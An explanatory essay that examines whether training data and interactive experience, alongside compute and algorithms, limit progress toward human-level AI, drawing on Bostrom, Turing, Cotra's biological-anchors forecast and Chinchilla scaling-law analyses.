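# Training data and interactive experience as a third constraint on human-level AI

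## The two-factor picture: enough hardware and the right algorithm

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothetical computer system that could do the intellectual work people do, about as well as they do it. Researchers have forecast its arrival since the 1950s, and many of these forecasts rest on two inputs, compute and algorithms. Compute is the arithmetic a computer does. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and rate machines by their FLOP per second. An algorithm is the procedure the machine follows. The two-factor picture is the view that human-level AI requires only enough hardware and the right algorithms.

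Critics of this picture point to a third input, data and experience. Today's AI systems acquire most of their abilities by learning from text that people have written, recordings of the world, or the results of their own actions. If this material ran short, it would become the binding constraint, meaning that more of the other inputs would help little. The dispute is over whether such a shortage could hold AI back even where the hardware is good enough.

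### From an estimate of the brain to a date

The two-factor picture is attractive because it turns a vague question into a short calculation. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) did this calculation with 1997 figures. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses (the connections between neurons), 100 signals a second through each synapse and 5 bits a signal to get roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second, which he considered close to an upper limit. His lower figure, 10¹⁴, came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had compared the human retina with the computing a robot needs to detect edges and scaled the result up to a whole brain. The fastest supercomputer then ran at 1.5 × 10¹². If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. For the algorithm, Bostrom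 made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would need about fifteen years to learn enough about the brain for engineers to copy its principles.

Later work has not changed the range much. For *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods of estimation. The method he trusts most assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and a firing rate of 0.1 to 1 times a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals through synapses every second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%. The experts disagree, and the figures estimate how much computation would be sufficient, so a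 better design than the brain's might need less.

Brain-scale compute is hardware that performs about as many useful operations per second as these estimates give for a human brain. By Carlsmith's central figure, such hardware already exists. In 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and a single graphics processor costing about $10,000 performed up to 10¹⁴.

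The price of compute then determines when a given project can afford the machine. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI stands for transformative AI), Cotra (2020) based a much longer forecast on estimates of the brain and assumed that the price of compute halves about every two and a half years. At that rate, a machine that costs $1 billion today would cost $100 million in a little over eight years.

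Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave reasons for this emphasis on compute in its 2022 guide to Cotra's forecast. Many of the successful algorithms had been proposed decades earlier but became competitive only with more compute. Compute had grown about 10-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had improved about 44-fold since 2012. Compute is also easy to measure, whereas data and algorithms lack standard units. This last point is about convenience and does not suggest that data is plentiful.

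The hardware half of the 1998 calculation held up well. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which exceeded Moravec's estimate. He added that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. This was consistent with his argument, since he had allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers would have exclusive use of such machines, and a defender of the two-factor picture can always answer that the algorithm was still missing. But a learner with too little experience would have produced the same result, so we cannot distinguish the two explanations from the hardware record alone.

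### What goes into a modern system

A neural network, the kind of program behind most of today's leading AI systems, is a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Programmers write the arithmetic, but training sets the parameters. The computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the target, shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next example.

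The first and largest stage of training a language model is pretraining. Software splits text into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than a word, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The correct answer is always the next token in the text, so nobody has to label anything, and developers can use whatever people have written for other purposes.

Cotra illustrated the later stages with a system for customer-service calls. Once a model had learned to write passable English from general web text, its developers would train it further on transcripts of real calls to predict what the company's staff would say. The transcripts contain far less text than the web, and only a company that records its calls has them. Finally, supervisors or customers would rate the calls that the model handled, and the developers would train it to earn higher ratings.

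The last step is a case of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system acts, each attempt is scored, and training makes what scored well more likely. The system needs an environment to act in while it learns, which may be a game, a software sandbox (a sealed-off computer where mistakes do no harm), a simulated world or the real one. It also needs a task, which is the instruction to carry out, and a grader, which scores the result. If the environment is a sandbox containing a faulty program, for example, the task may be to repair the fault, and the grader may run the program's tests and report whether they pass. Cotra lists several such signals for code, including whether it runs without errors, whether it passes its tests, and how human reviewers rate it.

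At this stage, the system produces much of its own data by trying things and observing the results. This is called interactive experience, as opposed to recordings of what others did. How much a developer can collect depends on the available tasks, environments and graders, as well as the compute for running attempts. Go is an easy case because a short program can apply the rules and determine the winner, which allowed DeepMind to train AlphaGo Zero on about 5 million games. No such program exists for a customer-service call. Cotra's remedy is to train a second model to predict human ratings and use its predictions as scores, but that model also has to be trained on ratings from people.

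Carlsmith points out that training turns compute, data and other resources into software that nobody would know how to write directly. In the two-factor picture, "the right algorithm" therefore conflates the learning procedure, which researchers may discover, with the finished parameters, which exist only after that procedure has processed a great deal of data. The picture fits hand-written programs better than programs that learn. For this reason, Carlsmith warns that hardware able to run a system may be available while the resources for training it, including data, remain substantially out of reach.

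### Turing's child machine

The idea that a machine would need experience is as old as the field. Turing (1950) introduced the imitation game, a test in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation, and expected engineers to provide adequate hardware for it. He would have been surprised if good play required more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage, and he thought existing machines were probably fast enough. He saw programming as the difficulty, because sixty people working at his own pace of about a thousand digits a day would need fifty years to write the program.

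To get around this, Turing proposed writing a program for a child's mind and educating it. He first distinguished three components of an adult mind: its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. On the next page he divided the problem into two parts, the child program and the education process, and left out the other experience.

Turing did not argue for leaving out experience other than education. The closest he came was to remark that we need not worry much about whether the machine has eyes or legs, since the case of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, shows that education can take place wherever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. Her case is good evidence that a mind can develop without sight and hearing, but it shows less about experience in general, because Keller could touch and handle things and move about all day, outside any lesson.

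Turing also assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. This is an assumption about sample efficiency, or how much a learner gains from a given amount of data, and it can be far off. AlphaGo Zero trained on about 5 million games of Go, which would take a person playing ten games a day almost 1,400 years. The comparison overstates human sample efficiency because it leaves out the years of other learning that people bring to the game, but Turing left out that component too.

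Turing anticipated a difficulty of present-day reinforcement learning. He reasoned that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed their number. He imagined a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. Similarly, a grader that reports only pass or fail gives at most one bit for an attempt that may have taken thousands of steps. Turing wanted other, "unemotional" channels alongside the rewards, so that the teacher could give instructions in a language. Pretraining on text now serves much of that purpose.

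At the end of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing described two ways to start building machines that could compete with people intellectually. One was to begin with an abstract activity such as chess. The other was to give a machine the best sense organs money can buy and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought both should be tried.

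### Bostrom's cameras and his library

Turing made education half of the problem, but Bostrom's 1998 paper gives experience much less space. Bostrom wanted machines to learn as a child does, by interacting with adults and objects. Besides hardware and learning rules, he wrote, this takes an adequate initial architecture and "a rich flux of sensory input". He judged the sensory input "easily provided even with present technology". Video cameras, microphones and tactile sensors would supply it, and robot limbs and a speaker would let the machine interact. He covers the matter in three sentences, and his conclusion considers only hardware and software.

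He saw the initial architecture as the more serious obstacle, because if each human ability depended on its own inborn circuitry, engineers might never manage to copy it all. He answered with evidence that the cortex starts out flexible. When experimenters routed visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. He concluded from such cases that most of the information in the specialised adult brain comes from self-organisation and perceptual input, and comparatively little from the genes.

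This conclusion makes the algorithm look easier, but the less a newborn brain contains, the more its experience has to supply, and Bostrom had given experience only three sentences. His paper does offer a partial defence. One can copy a trained system's parameters to other machines without repeating the training, so a society of machines, unlike a human one, would need to go through a given stretch of experience only once. This reduces the training needed per machine, but the first machine still has to get its experience from somewhere.

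Bostrom (2014) names the third input "content" in *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter of *Superintelligence*. He asks how quickly a system that has reached human level could go beyond it, and finds three things to improve: its algorithms, its hardware and its content. Content means the parts of the software outside the core algorithmic architecture, such as stored percepts, libraries of specialised skills and inventories of knowledge. He concedes that for many systems the line between content and architecture is far from sharp.

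In that chapter, Bostrom treats content as already plentiful. He imagines a machine that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at the speed of TextRunner, a research program that worked with 500 million web pages. Within a few weeks, the imagined machine has mastered everything in the Library of Congress and knows more than any human being. He describes a possible "content overhang", a stock of ready-made material such as the Internet that becomes available to a system once it reaches human parity.

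In a comment on *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on the book, one reader asked why a system near human level would not already have read most of the Internet while learning to read. Another participant replied that weaker systems might be unable to read, so all of that material would become available at once when a system gained the ability. Bostrom had already written that the overhang exists only if the system reaches human level without access to the material or without being able to digest it.

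The way language models are trained has since proved the objector right. Developers give them web text in the first stage of training, and models far below human level have learned a great deal from it. By the time a system built this way approaches human ability, it has already used much of the material that was supposed to take it further. A third participant worried instead that fast reading gives only theoretical knowledge, while real learning comes from practice, setbacks and reflection on them.

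That worry also applies to the cameras of 1998. A camera over a busy street can supply images indefinitely, but the images come with no task or score, and they don't show what would have happened if the learner had acted differently. Robot limbs would let the learner act and see the consequences, but only at the speed of the physical world, and the robots would cost money. Bostrom was right that the sensors are easy to buy. Once computers are powerful enough, is it equally easy to supply the kind and amount of experience a learning algorithm needs?

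## What would make data a constraint in its own right

The argument that experience would be hard to supply has three premises: a system can reach human-level ability only by learning from some body of experience, neither more compute nor better algorithms can easily supply that experience, and the experience will not exist by the time the compute does. If any of these is false, a shortage of data cannot delay human-level AI for long once the hardware is good enough.

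### What would refute the argument

Few people now dispute that human-level ability has to come from learning. Turing had already given up on writing the whole program by hand, and today's most capable programs learn. A system whose broad competence came mostly from its design would refute this premise. A system that learned from very little, as people do compared with language models, would leave the premise intact but make a shortage of data unlikely, because it would show that the body of experience can be small.

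The claim that compute and algorithms cannot easily supply experience is already false for Go, where AlphaGo Zero could use more compute to play more games against itself. Refuting the claim in general would require doing the same for work that has no fixed rules and no winner, for instance by having models write their own training material and improve from it without further human help.

A better algorithm could also refute the claim that data is a constraint in its own right, by reaching the same ability from a fraction of the data. This has happened at small scale. The Slowrun challenge gives competitors 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute, and the model that best predicts unseen text wins. The baseline in *q0* (2026) uses those 100 million tokens to get a result that takes a reference model a billion. But 100 million tokens is tiny by current standards, and nobody knows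 whether the tenfold saving would hold at a much larger scale.

Whether the experience will exist in time depends on how much people have already recorded and how fast they could record more. In a 2026 article on data bottlenecks, Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI developers would have 300 years of experience of that job within four months. But the estimate assumes worldwide cooperation, and that much experience would be enough only for a learning algorithm that needs no more than a person does, so the estimate shouldn't reassure anyone who doubts that such an algorithm is coming.

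### A binding constraint in numbers

A formula for language models makes it possible to say exactly when data is the binding constraint. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this equation to the results:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

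L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The size term, A/Nᵃ, is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the data term, B/Dᵇ, is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The constants A, B, E, a and b come from the fit.

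A larger model reduces only the size term, so data is the binding constraint when the data term makes up most of the avoidable loss. Extra parameters, and the compute to train them, can then remove only the rest.

Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers had been training their models on too little data even though more was available. Earlier work had advised them to spend a tenfold increase in compute on a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more tokens. DeepMind's Gopher accordingly had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. With roughly the same compute, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, and Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the usual rule. Gopher's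 developers could have removed the constraint by training a smaller model on more text. Data is a constraint in its own right only when developers can't remove it this way.

Suppose a model has 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, which is within the usual range for the number of synapses in the brain, and is trained on 3 × 10¹⁴ tokens. With the published constants (A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7, b = 0.28), the size term of the loss is about 0.005 and the data term is about 0.036, roughly seven times as large. With the same data, even an infinitely large model would remove only 0.005 of the 0.041 that remains above the floor. Doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles the training compute, but doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 0.001, while doubling the tokens lowers it by about 0.006. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the model would need 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens.

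The published constants were unreliable. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a figure in the 2022 paper and repeated the fit. They found that the original optimiser had stopped too early, which the 2022 team confirmed, and that rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit worse still. For a model like Chinchilla, the published constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter. The new ones (A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, b = 0.3658) imply about 20, which matches the ratio the team used to train it. The table below gives the size and data terms under both sets of constants.

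| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term, published | Data term, published | Size term, replication | Data term, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10¹¹ | 0.052 | 0.251 | 0.050 | 0.132 |
| Chinchilla | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10¹² | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.081 | 0.075 |
| Brain-sized, 1 token per parameter | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| Brain-sized, 20 tokens per parameter | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

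With the replication's constants, the data term of the brain-sized model at one token per parameter is about 2.4 times the size term instead of seven times, so data is still the larger constraint, but by less. At 20 tokens per parameter, the two terms are nearly equal. These constants are more credible because they fit the original runs better.

Both calculations extrapolate a long way. The brain-sized model has almost 19,000 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit and trains on 600 times as many tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that errors in the original parameter counts do not meaningfully change the 20-to-1 ratio, but that check covers only the fitted range. In the tests in *Skaling* (2026), the formula's error was three to seven times as large far outside the range as inside it. The seven-to-one ratio is better taken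 as an illustration of a binding constraint than as a forecast.

Hoffmann and colleagues never repeated any text, so D stood both for how much text they had and for how long they trained. These quantities differ when developers run out of fresh text and train on the same tokens again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that up to four passes are nearly as good as new text, after which the gains from more compute fall off quickly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the 20-to-1 rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, and that developers who want a small model that is cheap to run deliberately train it on far more tokens than the rule calls for.

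The example also assumes an enormous amount of compute. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so even the run with one token per parameter comes to 5.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Finishing it in 100 days would take about 60 million machines running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the speed Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match one brain. When brain-scale hardware first exists, a developer training a model of this size would therefore run short of compute before data became the only obstacle. Carlsmith's warning about the gap between running a system and training it applies to compute as well as to data.

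Finally, the loss measures how well a model predicts text. Under the formula, the brain-sized model's avoidable loss is between a tenth and a sixth of Chinchilla's, even at one token per parameter, but the formula does not show whether removing the rest would make a large difference to what the model can do. It also does not cover skills that are absent from the text.

### Better data counted as better algorithms

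The usual measure of algorithmic progress includes improvements in data, which is a problem for the argument that data isn't a separate input. Defenders of the two-factor picture can argue that a better algorithm learns more from the same tokens, so an apparent shortage of data may be a shortage of ideas, and that algorithms have improved very quickly.

Algorithmic progress is measured by how much compute a newer method saves in reaching the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 on two standard test texts, and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. The central estimate implies a reduction by a factor of about 22,000 over the whole period. Such estimates can include any improvement that doesn't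 come from compute. Epoch AI's page *AI software progress*, which tracks these gains, explicitly includes data quality. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) statistically estimates a single value for a model's "algorithmic quality" from its capabilities and training compute, so better training data would raise this value just as a better design would.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that forecasters should treat data as a third term alongside compute and algorithms. The open language model Qwen3 performs far better than the older open model Llama 2, though their architectures and training setups are practically identical. He attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's larger dataset, which its developers aimed at the skills people test. He admits that he presents little detailed evidence, and proposes testing the claim by training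 old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute to see which change brings the gains.

Two later studies tried to separate the inputs by experiment, starting from opposite ends. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started with the algorithms in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones to see how much more compute it needed. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move from the earlier LSTM design to the transformer, reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten at this scale.

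They then found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimated a total saving of a factor of 3,360, with two changes accounting for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. One is the switch to transformers. The other, worth a factor of 3.7, is the move to the balance between parameters and tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, which meant training smaller models on more text. So one of these two gains was available only to developers with more data.

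A 6.5-fold gap remains between 3,360 and 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues list better data selection as one of several possible explanations, along with the uncertainty of their own extrapolation. That uncertainty is large because their runs stop several orders of magnitude below 2023 training budgets. Changing the difference in slope between the two designs by 25% can move the total as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. They ran no experiments on datasets, because loss is a poor way to compare models trained on different text. Using other people's work, they estimated that data contributed at most about a threefold gain, and they called this estimate highly uncertain.

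Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran something close to Millidge's experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. They trained combinations of the two from scratch with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At the largest budget, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Moving from the 2019 recipe and text to those of 2025 reduced it by a factor of about 15 over the six years, or 1.57 a year, while multiplying the two separate gains would give 44. The gains therefore overlap, so one can't simply assign a percentage of progress to each.

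These results conflict less than they seem to, because they use different measures. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss, which improves little with text that teaches the skills people want, while Patel and Han measured benchmark scores, which improve a great deal. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes a similar point about three well-known estimates, which all imply a halving every six to eight months but measure different things.

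Patel and Han also expect their result to overstate the role of data at the frontier. Careful filtering helps small models more than large ones because small models have little capacity. Much of the work on model design has also gone into making very large training runs possible, and that benefit doesn't show up in a small experiment. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, reviews the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He thinks that better data and the growing advantage of a few designs both matter, but he isn't convinced that either accounts for the numbers.

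The most important consequence for the two-factor picture is that forecasters who extend the trend in algorithmic progress also assume, usually without saying so, that data will keep improving at the old rate. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same scrape of the web, which they describe as consuming a finite stock. But the improvement came from research, and they quote the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could find many such improvements by simply testing one selection against another. To that extent, better data is like a better algorithm, because a developer can get it with compute and ingenuity. This works only for text that is already in the scrape.

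### Quantity, quality and coverage

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "data" for different shortages. Forethought distinguishes data quantity, quality and coverage, a division it credits to Herbie Bradley. Quantity means more of what a developer already has, such as more encyclopaedia articles or more programming tasks of the same difficulty. Quality means examples that teach the same skills at a higher standard, such as expert step-by-step solutions to hard mathematical problems, or the data left after filtering out poor material. Coverage means examples of knowledge and skills the dataset lacks. Forethought's example is a record of an expert building a financial model in a spreadsheet, where the earlier data had shown only finished models.

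In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, D is the number of training tokens. Filtering the data changes the formula's constants, so one filtered token can reduce the loss as much as several unfiltered ones. The formula has no term for coverage, the range of subjects in the data, because it describes how well a model predicts text like the text it trained on. A model could get very close to the lowest possible loss on web text and still know little about operating a particular machine, if nobody had written down how to do it.

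A shortage in the amount of data is the easiest kind to relieve. Developers can train on the same text more than once, and more efficient algorithms need less of it. Forethought adds that research on algorithms doesn't require ever more data, because researchers can reuse the same tokens in every experiment.

Data quality is harder to raise beyond a certain point. So far, developers have mostly improved it by extracting what people already know, either by filtering the web or by paying specialists to demonstrate their work. Forethought calls the best material of this kind the "human-quality ceiling". To go above it, an AI company would have to construct better examples than any person can provide. This is possible because people can often set and check problems they cannot solve, and reinforcement learning already produces some data above the ceiling. Forethought expects progress to slow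 only once, at the ceiling, because each later step is harder by about the same amount. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that checking remains feasible as the problems get harder. For work such as deciding which research is worth doing, checking may take years.

The strongest case for treating data as a separate constraint is that it covers some skills much better than others. Forethought notes that data on writing code is abundant, while data demonstrating good research judgement is much scarcer. If what a model learns in one area transfers only weakly to others, developers may have to build data for most parts of a researcher's work, by recording people's screens or constructing large numbers of tasks. Forethought considers it plausible that this would significantly delay the automation of AI research. More compute would probably not help much. Training on finished spreadsheets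 a thousand more times would not show a model how an expert built them, although a model that could check its attempts might work out its own method.

### Ten thousand times the compute

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a test that separates data from compute and algorithms. Suppose deep learning researchers suddenly had 10,000 times their current compute and algorithms ten years more advanced. Would they know what to train on to get much closer to general intelligence? If not, he argued, the environments in which systems learn will become a bottleneck unless someone works on them in the meantime.

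A sceptic could object that environments were not holding the field back in 2020. Nobody had failed at Go for lack of a good simulator, no single system could yet master the existing collection of Atari games, and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, had not completed even one full pass through its training text. Ngo accepted that the claim was much weaker for that year, but he was thinking about the coming decades and whether a different dataset would have brought existing methods much closer to general intelligence.

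For text, the formula partly answers the question. If parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion, 10,000 times the compute is enough to train a model 100 times larger on 100 times as many tokens. Starting from Chinchilla, that would be 1.4 × 10¹⁴ tokens, and researchers would know how to use the extra compute until they ran out of text.

How much ten more years of algorithmic progress would add depends heavily on what counts as an algorithm. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, it would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 30,000, but that rate may include gains from better data, which the test excludes. Patel and Han's figure for model recipes alone is a factor of 1.24 a year, or about nine over ten years. That is probably too low, since their experiment was small.

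For work that a computer can check, such as programming and much of mathematics, researchers would generate more problems to train on. It is much less clear what they would use to train AI to run a laboratory or a business, where records are patchy and the result of a decision may take years to appear. Whether data is a constraint in its own right also depends on whether many kinds of environment lead to general intelligence or only a few unusual ones.

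AI companies have since begun to pay for the missing material. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement learning environments. Millidge observed in 2025 that companies still spent much less on data than on compute. This is weak evidence against a severe shortage, because companies short of data would have good reason to move money from compute to data, unless the data they lack is not for sale.

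## How brain-based compute forecasts treat data

Cotra includes data in her forecast of transformative AI only as compute. By transformative AI, she means AI powerful enough to raise the growth rate of the economy about tenfold. She estimates how much experience a model somewhat larger than a brain would have to learn from, then calculates the compute needed to process it. The result is the same whether or not anyone could obtain the data.

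### The formula, term by term

Cotra derives several estimates of training compute from biology, which she calls anchors. The ones she has thought about most deeply use this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, which is the amount of thinking or perceiving a person does in one second. A computer can run a model faster than a person thinks, so a subjective second may take much less than a second of real time. Cotra sets F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for designs cruder than the brain's.

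She estimates P, the number of parameters, from F. In typical networks, each parameter uses 1 to 100 FLOP per run, and she expects 0.1 to 10 runs a second to be enough to match human speech, reading and reactions. Multiplying these gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. She settles on about 30, so a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She favours the higher ratios partly because smaller models need less data, so researchers would want to keep the number of parameters down.

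K·P^α is the number of samples a model with P parameters has to learn from. Cotra extrapolated it from existing models, with central values of 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α. Because α is below 1, a model with ten times the parameters needs only about 6.3 times the samples. A model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ samples, or slightly more than two per parameter.

H is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change made the system better or worse. A few words may be enough for a model that predicts the next word, but it may take years for one that runs a company. Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty and considers anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible.

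### From experience to compute

The total experience is H times the number of samples, and the compute is the total experience times F. The table gives both for the middle of each of Cotra's three horizon ranges.

| Effective horizon | Samples | Total experience in subjective years | Training FLOP from the single values above | Cotra's median FLOP | Probability she assigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
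| Short: 32 seconds | 6.5 × 10¹⁴ | 660 million | 2 × 10³² | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Medium: 8.8 hours | 6.5 × 10¹⁴ | 650 billion | 2 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long: 1 year | 6.5 × 10¹⁴ | 650 trillion | 2 × 10³⁸ | 10³⁸ | 15% |

Her medians differ from the products because she combined probability distributions for the terms instead of single values. The remaining 35% of the probability covers other anchors and the possibility that none of them is right.

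The number of samples is the same in every row, so the millionfold difference in compute comes entirely from the horizon. The amount of experience required differs by the same factor, which matters more for the supply of data. Cotra estimates that GPT-3's training text would take about 3,000 years to read at human speed, and that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 years of play. Even the short-horizon model would need over 1,600 times as much experience as AlphaStar.

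Eight billion people together accumulate 660 million years of experience in about a month, so at the short horizon one can at least imagine recording enough of it. At the long horizon, they would need about 80,000 years, so the model would have to generate nearly all of the experience itself.

Cotra imagines copies of a model that compete and cooperate in simulated worlds over episodes lasting several subjective years. Contact with people, she says, could supply only a tiny proportion of the data. In an alternative version, the model spends a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel, and a person then judges the result. But judging 6.5 × 10¹⁴ attempts at one second each would take a person about 20 million years, so another model would have to do almost all of the judging.

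### Why the horizon might be long or short

The case for long horizons rests on how much more experience current models need than people do. People reach professional level at StarCraft after a few years, while AlphaStar took 400,000 years. Cotra thinks a single model could transform the economy only if it learned new skills about as efficiently as a person, because it would have to take up jobs or research fields that its training had not fully covered. She doubts that researchers will soon write such an efficient learning procedure by hand and expects them to use meta-learning instead, in which a simple training procedure finds a model with its own, better way of learning.

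Natural selection apparently produced animals that learn efficiently, over generations that lasted months or years. By analogy, a model may need months or years of experience before developers can tell whether it learns better than a similar one. This is a reasonable starting point, but developers may find a way to score learning ability directly, which natural selection lacked.

Cotra also describes ways to shorten the horizon. Developers can train a model to imitate experts, or reward actions that people expect to turn out well, as adults praise a child for doing homework. Developers can also teach short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Skills that play out over a long time may also be simple enough to learn from few examples. OpenAI's program for the game Dota had a horizon of about two minutes in a game that lasts about twenty, but it played well because its excellent close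 combat made up for mediocre strategy.

The first two methods save compute by using a different kind of data. Imitation requires demonstrations from experts, and early rewards require people who can recognise good work before its results are in. The rating model from Cotra's customer-service example might need relatively little feedback from such people. Such a model helps where judges agree on what good work looks like, but does little for decisions that even experts can evaluate only years later.

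The horizon of a mixture of skills is especially hard to estimate. Suppose developers spend a share q of the training data on skills that take one second, the same share of the rest on skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. Cotra calculated an average horizon of 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2, which changes the compute by a factor of about 150,000. She had no firm view of what the mixture would be.

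### What the conversion leaves out

The formula does not account for data availability, so it gives the same answer whether the samples are on the web or impossible to get. Cotra's example of a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person illustrates this. She assumes one subjective hour per sample, 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10⁹ parameters, which gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. She estimates that this would have cost about $200 million, and she finds it unsurprising that nobody had spent that much on such a result.

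The same figures imply about 65 billion hours of play. For the model to learn how to learn, many of those hours would have to be in games it had not yet mastered, so someone would have to supply a great variety of games or write a program to generate them. Cotra attributes the limited success of meta-learning to models that were too small and horizons that were too short, but she states that she is "assuming that training data is not a bottleneck".

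Cotra also acknowledges the general problem. She notes in the report that, strictly speaking, her probabilities should be somewhat lower to allow for datasets and environments not being ready when the compute is. She discusses data and environment bottlenecks again in the fourth part, which responds to objections. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, she explained that she had focused mostly on when the computation would be affordable, and that missing data or environments might delay transformative AI beyond that date.

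Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was more direct in *Forecasting transformative AI*, where he explained the horizon in terms of tries. An AI that gets a million tries at writing the next sentence of a half-finished essay might learn to write whole essays without ever practising one from start to finish. He warned that for harder work, finding a way to give the AI a huge number of tries might be "prohibitively difficult".

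In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky wrote that the method "acts as if" compute were the only major blocker, and that it probably isn't. He said climate modelers try to include every major factor, whereas Cotra left out some that were almost certain to matter. He still used the method to set rough limits, giving transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He reasoned that by 2060 compute would be very plentiful and people would have had forty years to deal with the other obstacles.

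### Does money buy data?

Karnofsky also defended the method in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, had rejected it because he did not trust the anchors and expected a new way of building AI to make them irrelevant. Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky was mostly attacking assumptions Cotra had not made. In the discussion that followed, a commenter called greghb, who had worked on tests for language models, came much closer to identifying the method's weakness.

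In greghb's view, GPT-3 succeeded partly by luck. People had already written enormous amounts of text, and predicting the next word was an obvious use for it, so developers knew what to do with more compute. If that approach reached a limit, they would no longer know how to use it. A forecaster would therefore have to estimate which datasets and environments general intelligence requires, and greghb doubted that anyone knew. He wanted an analysis of this question as serious as the analysis of compute.

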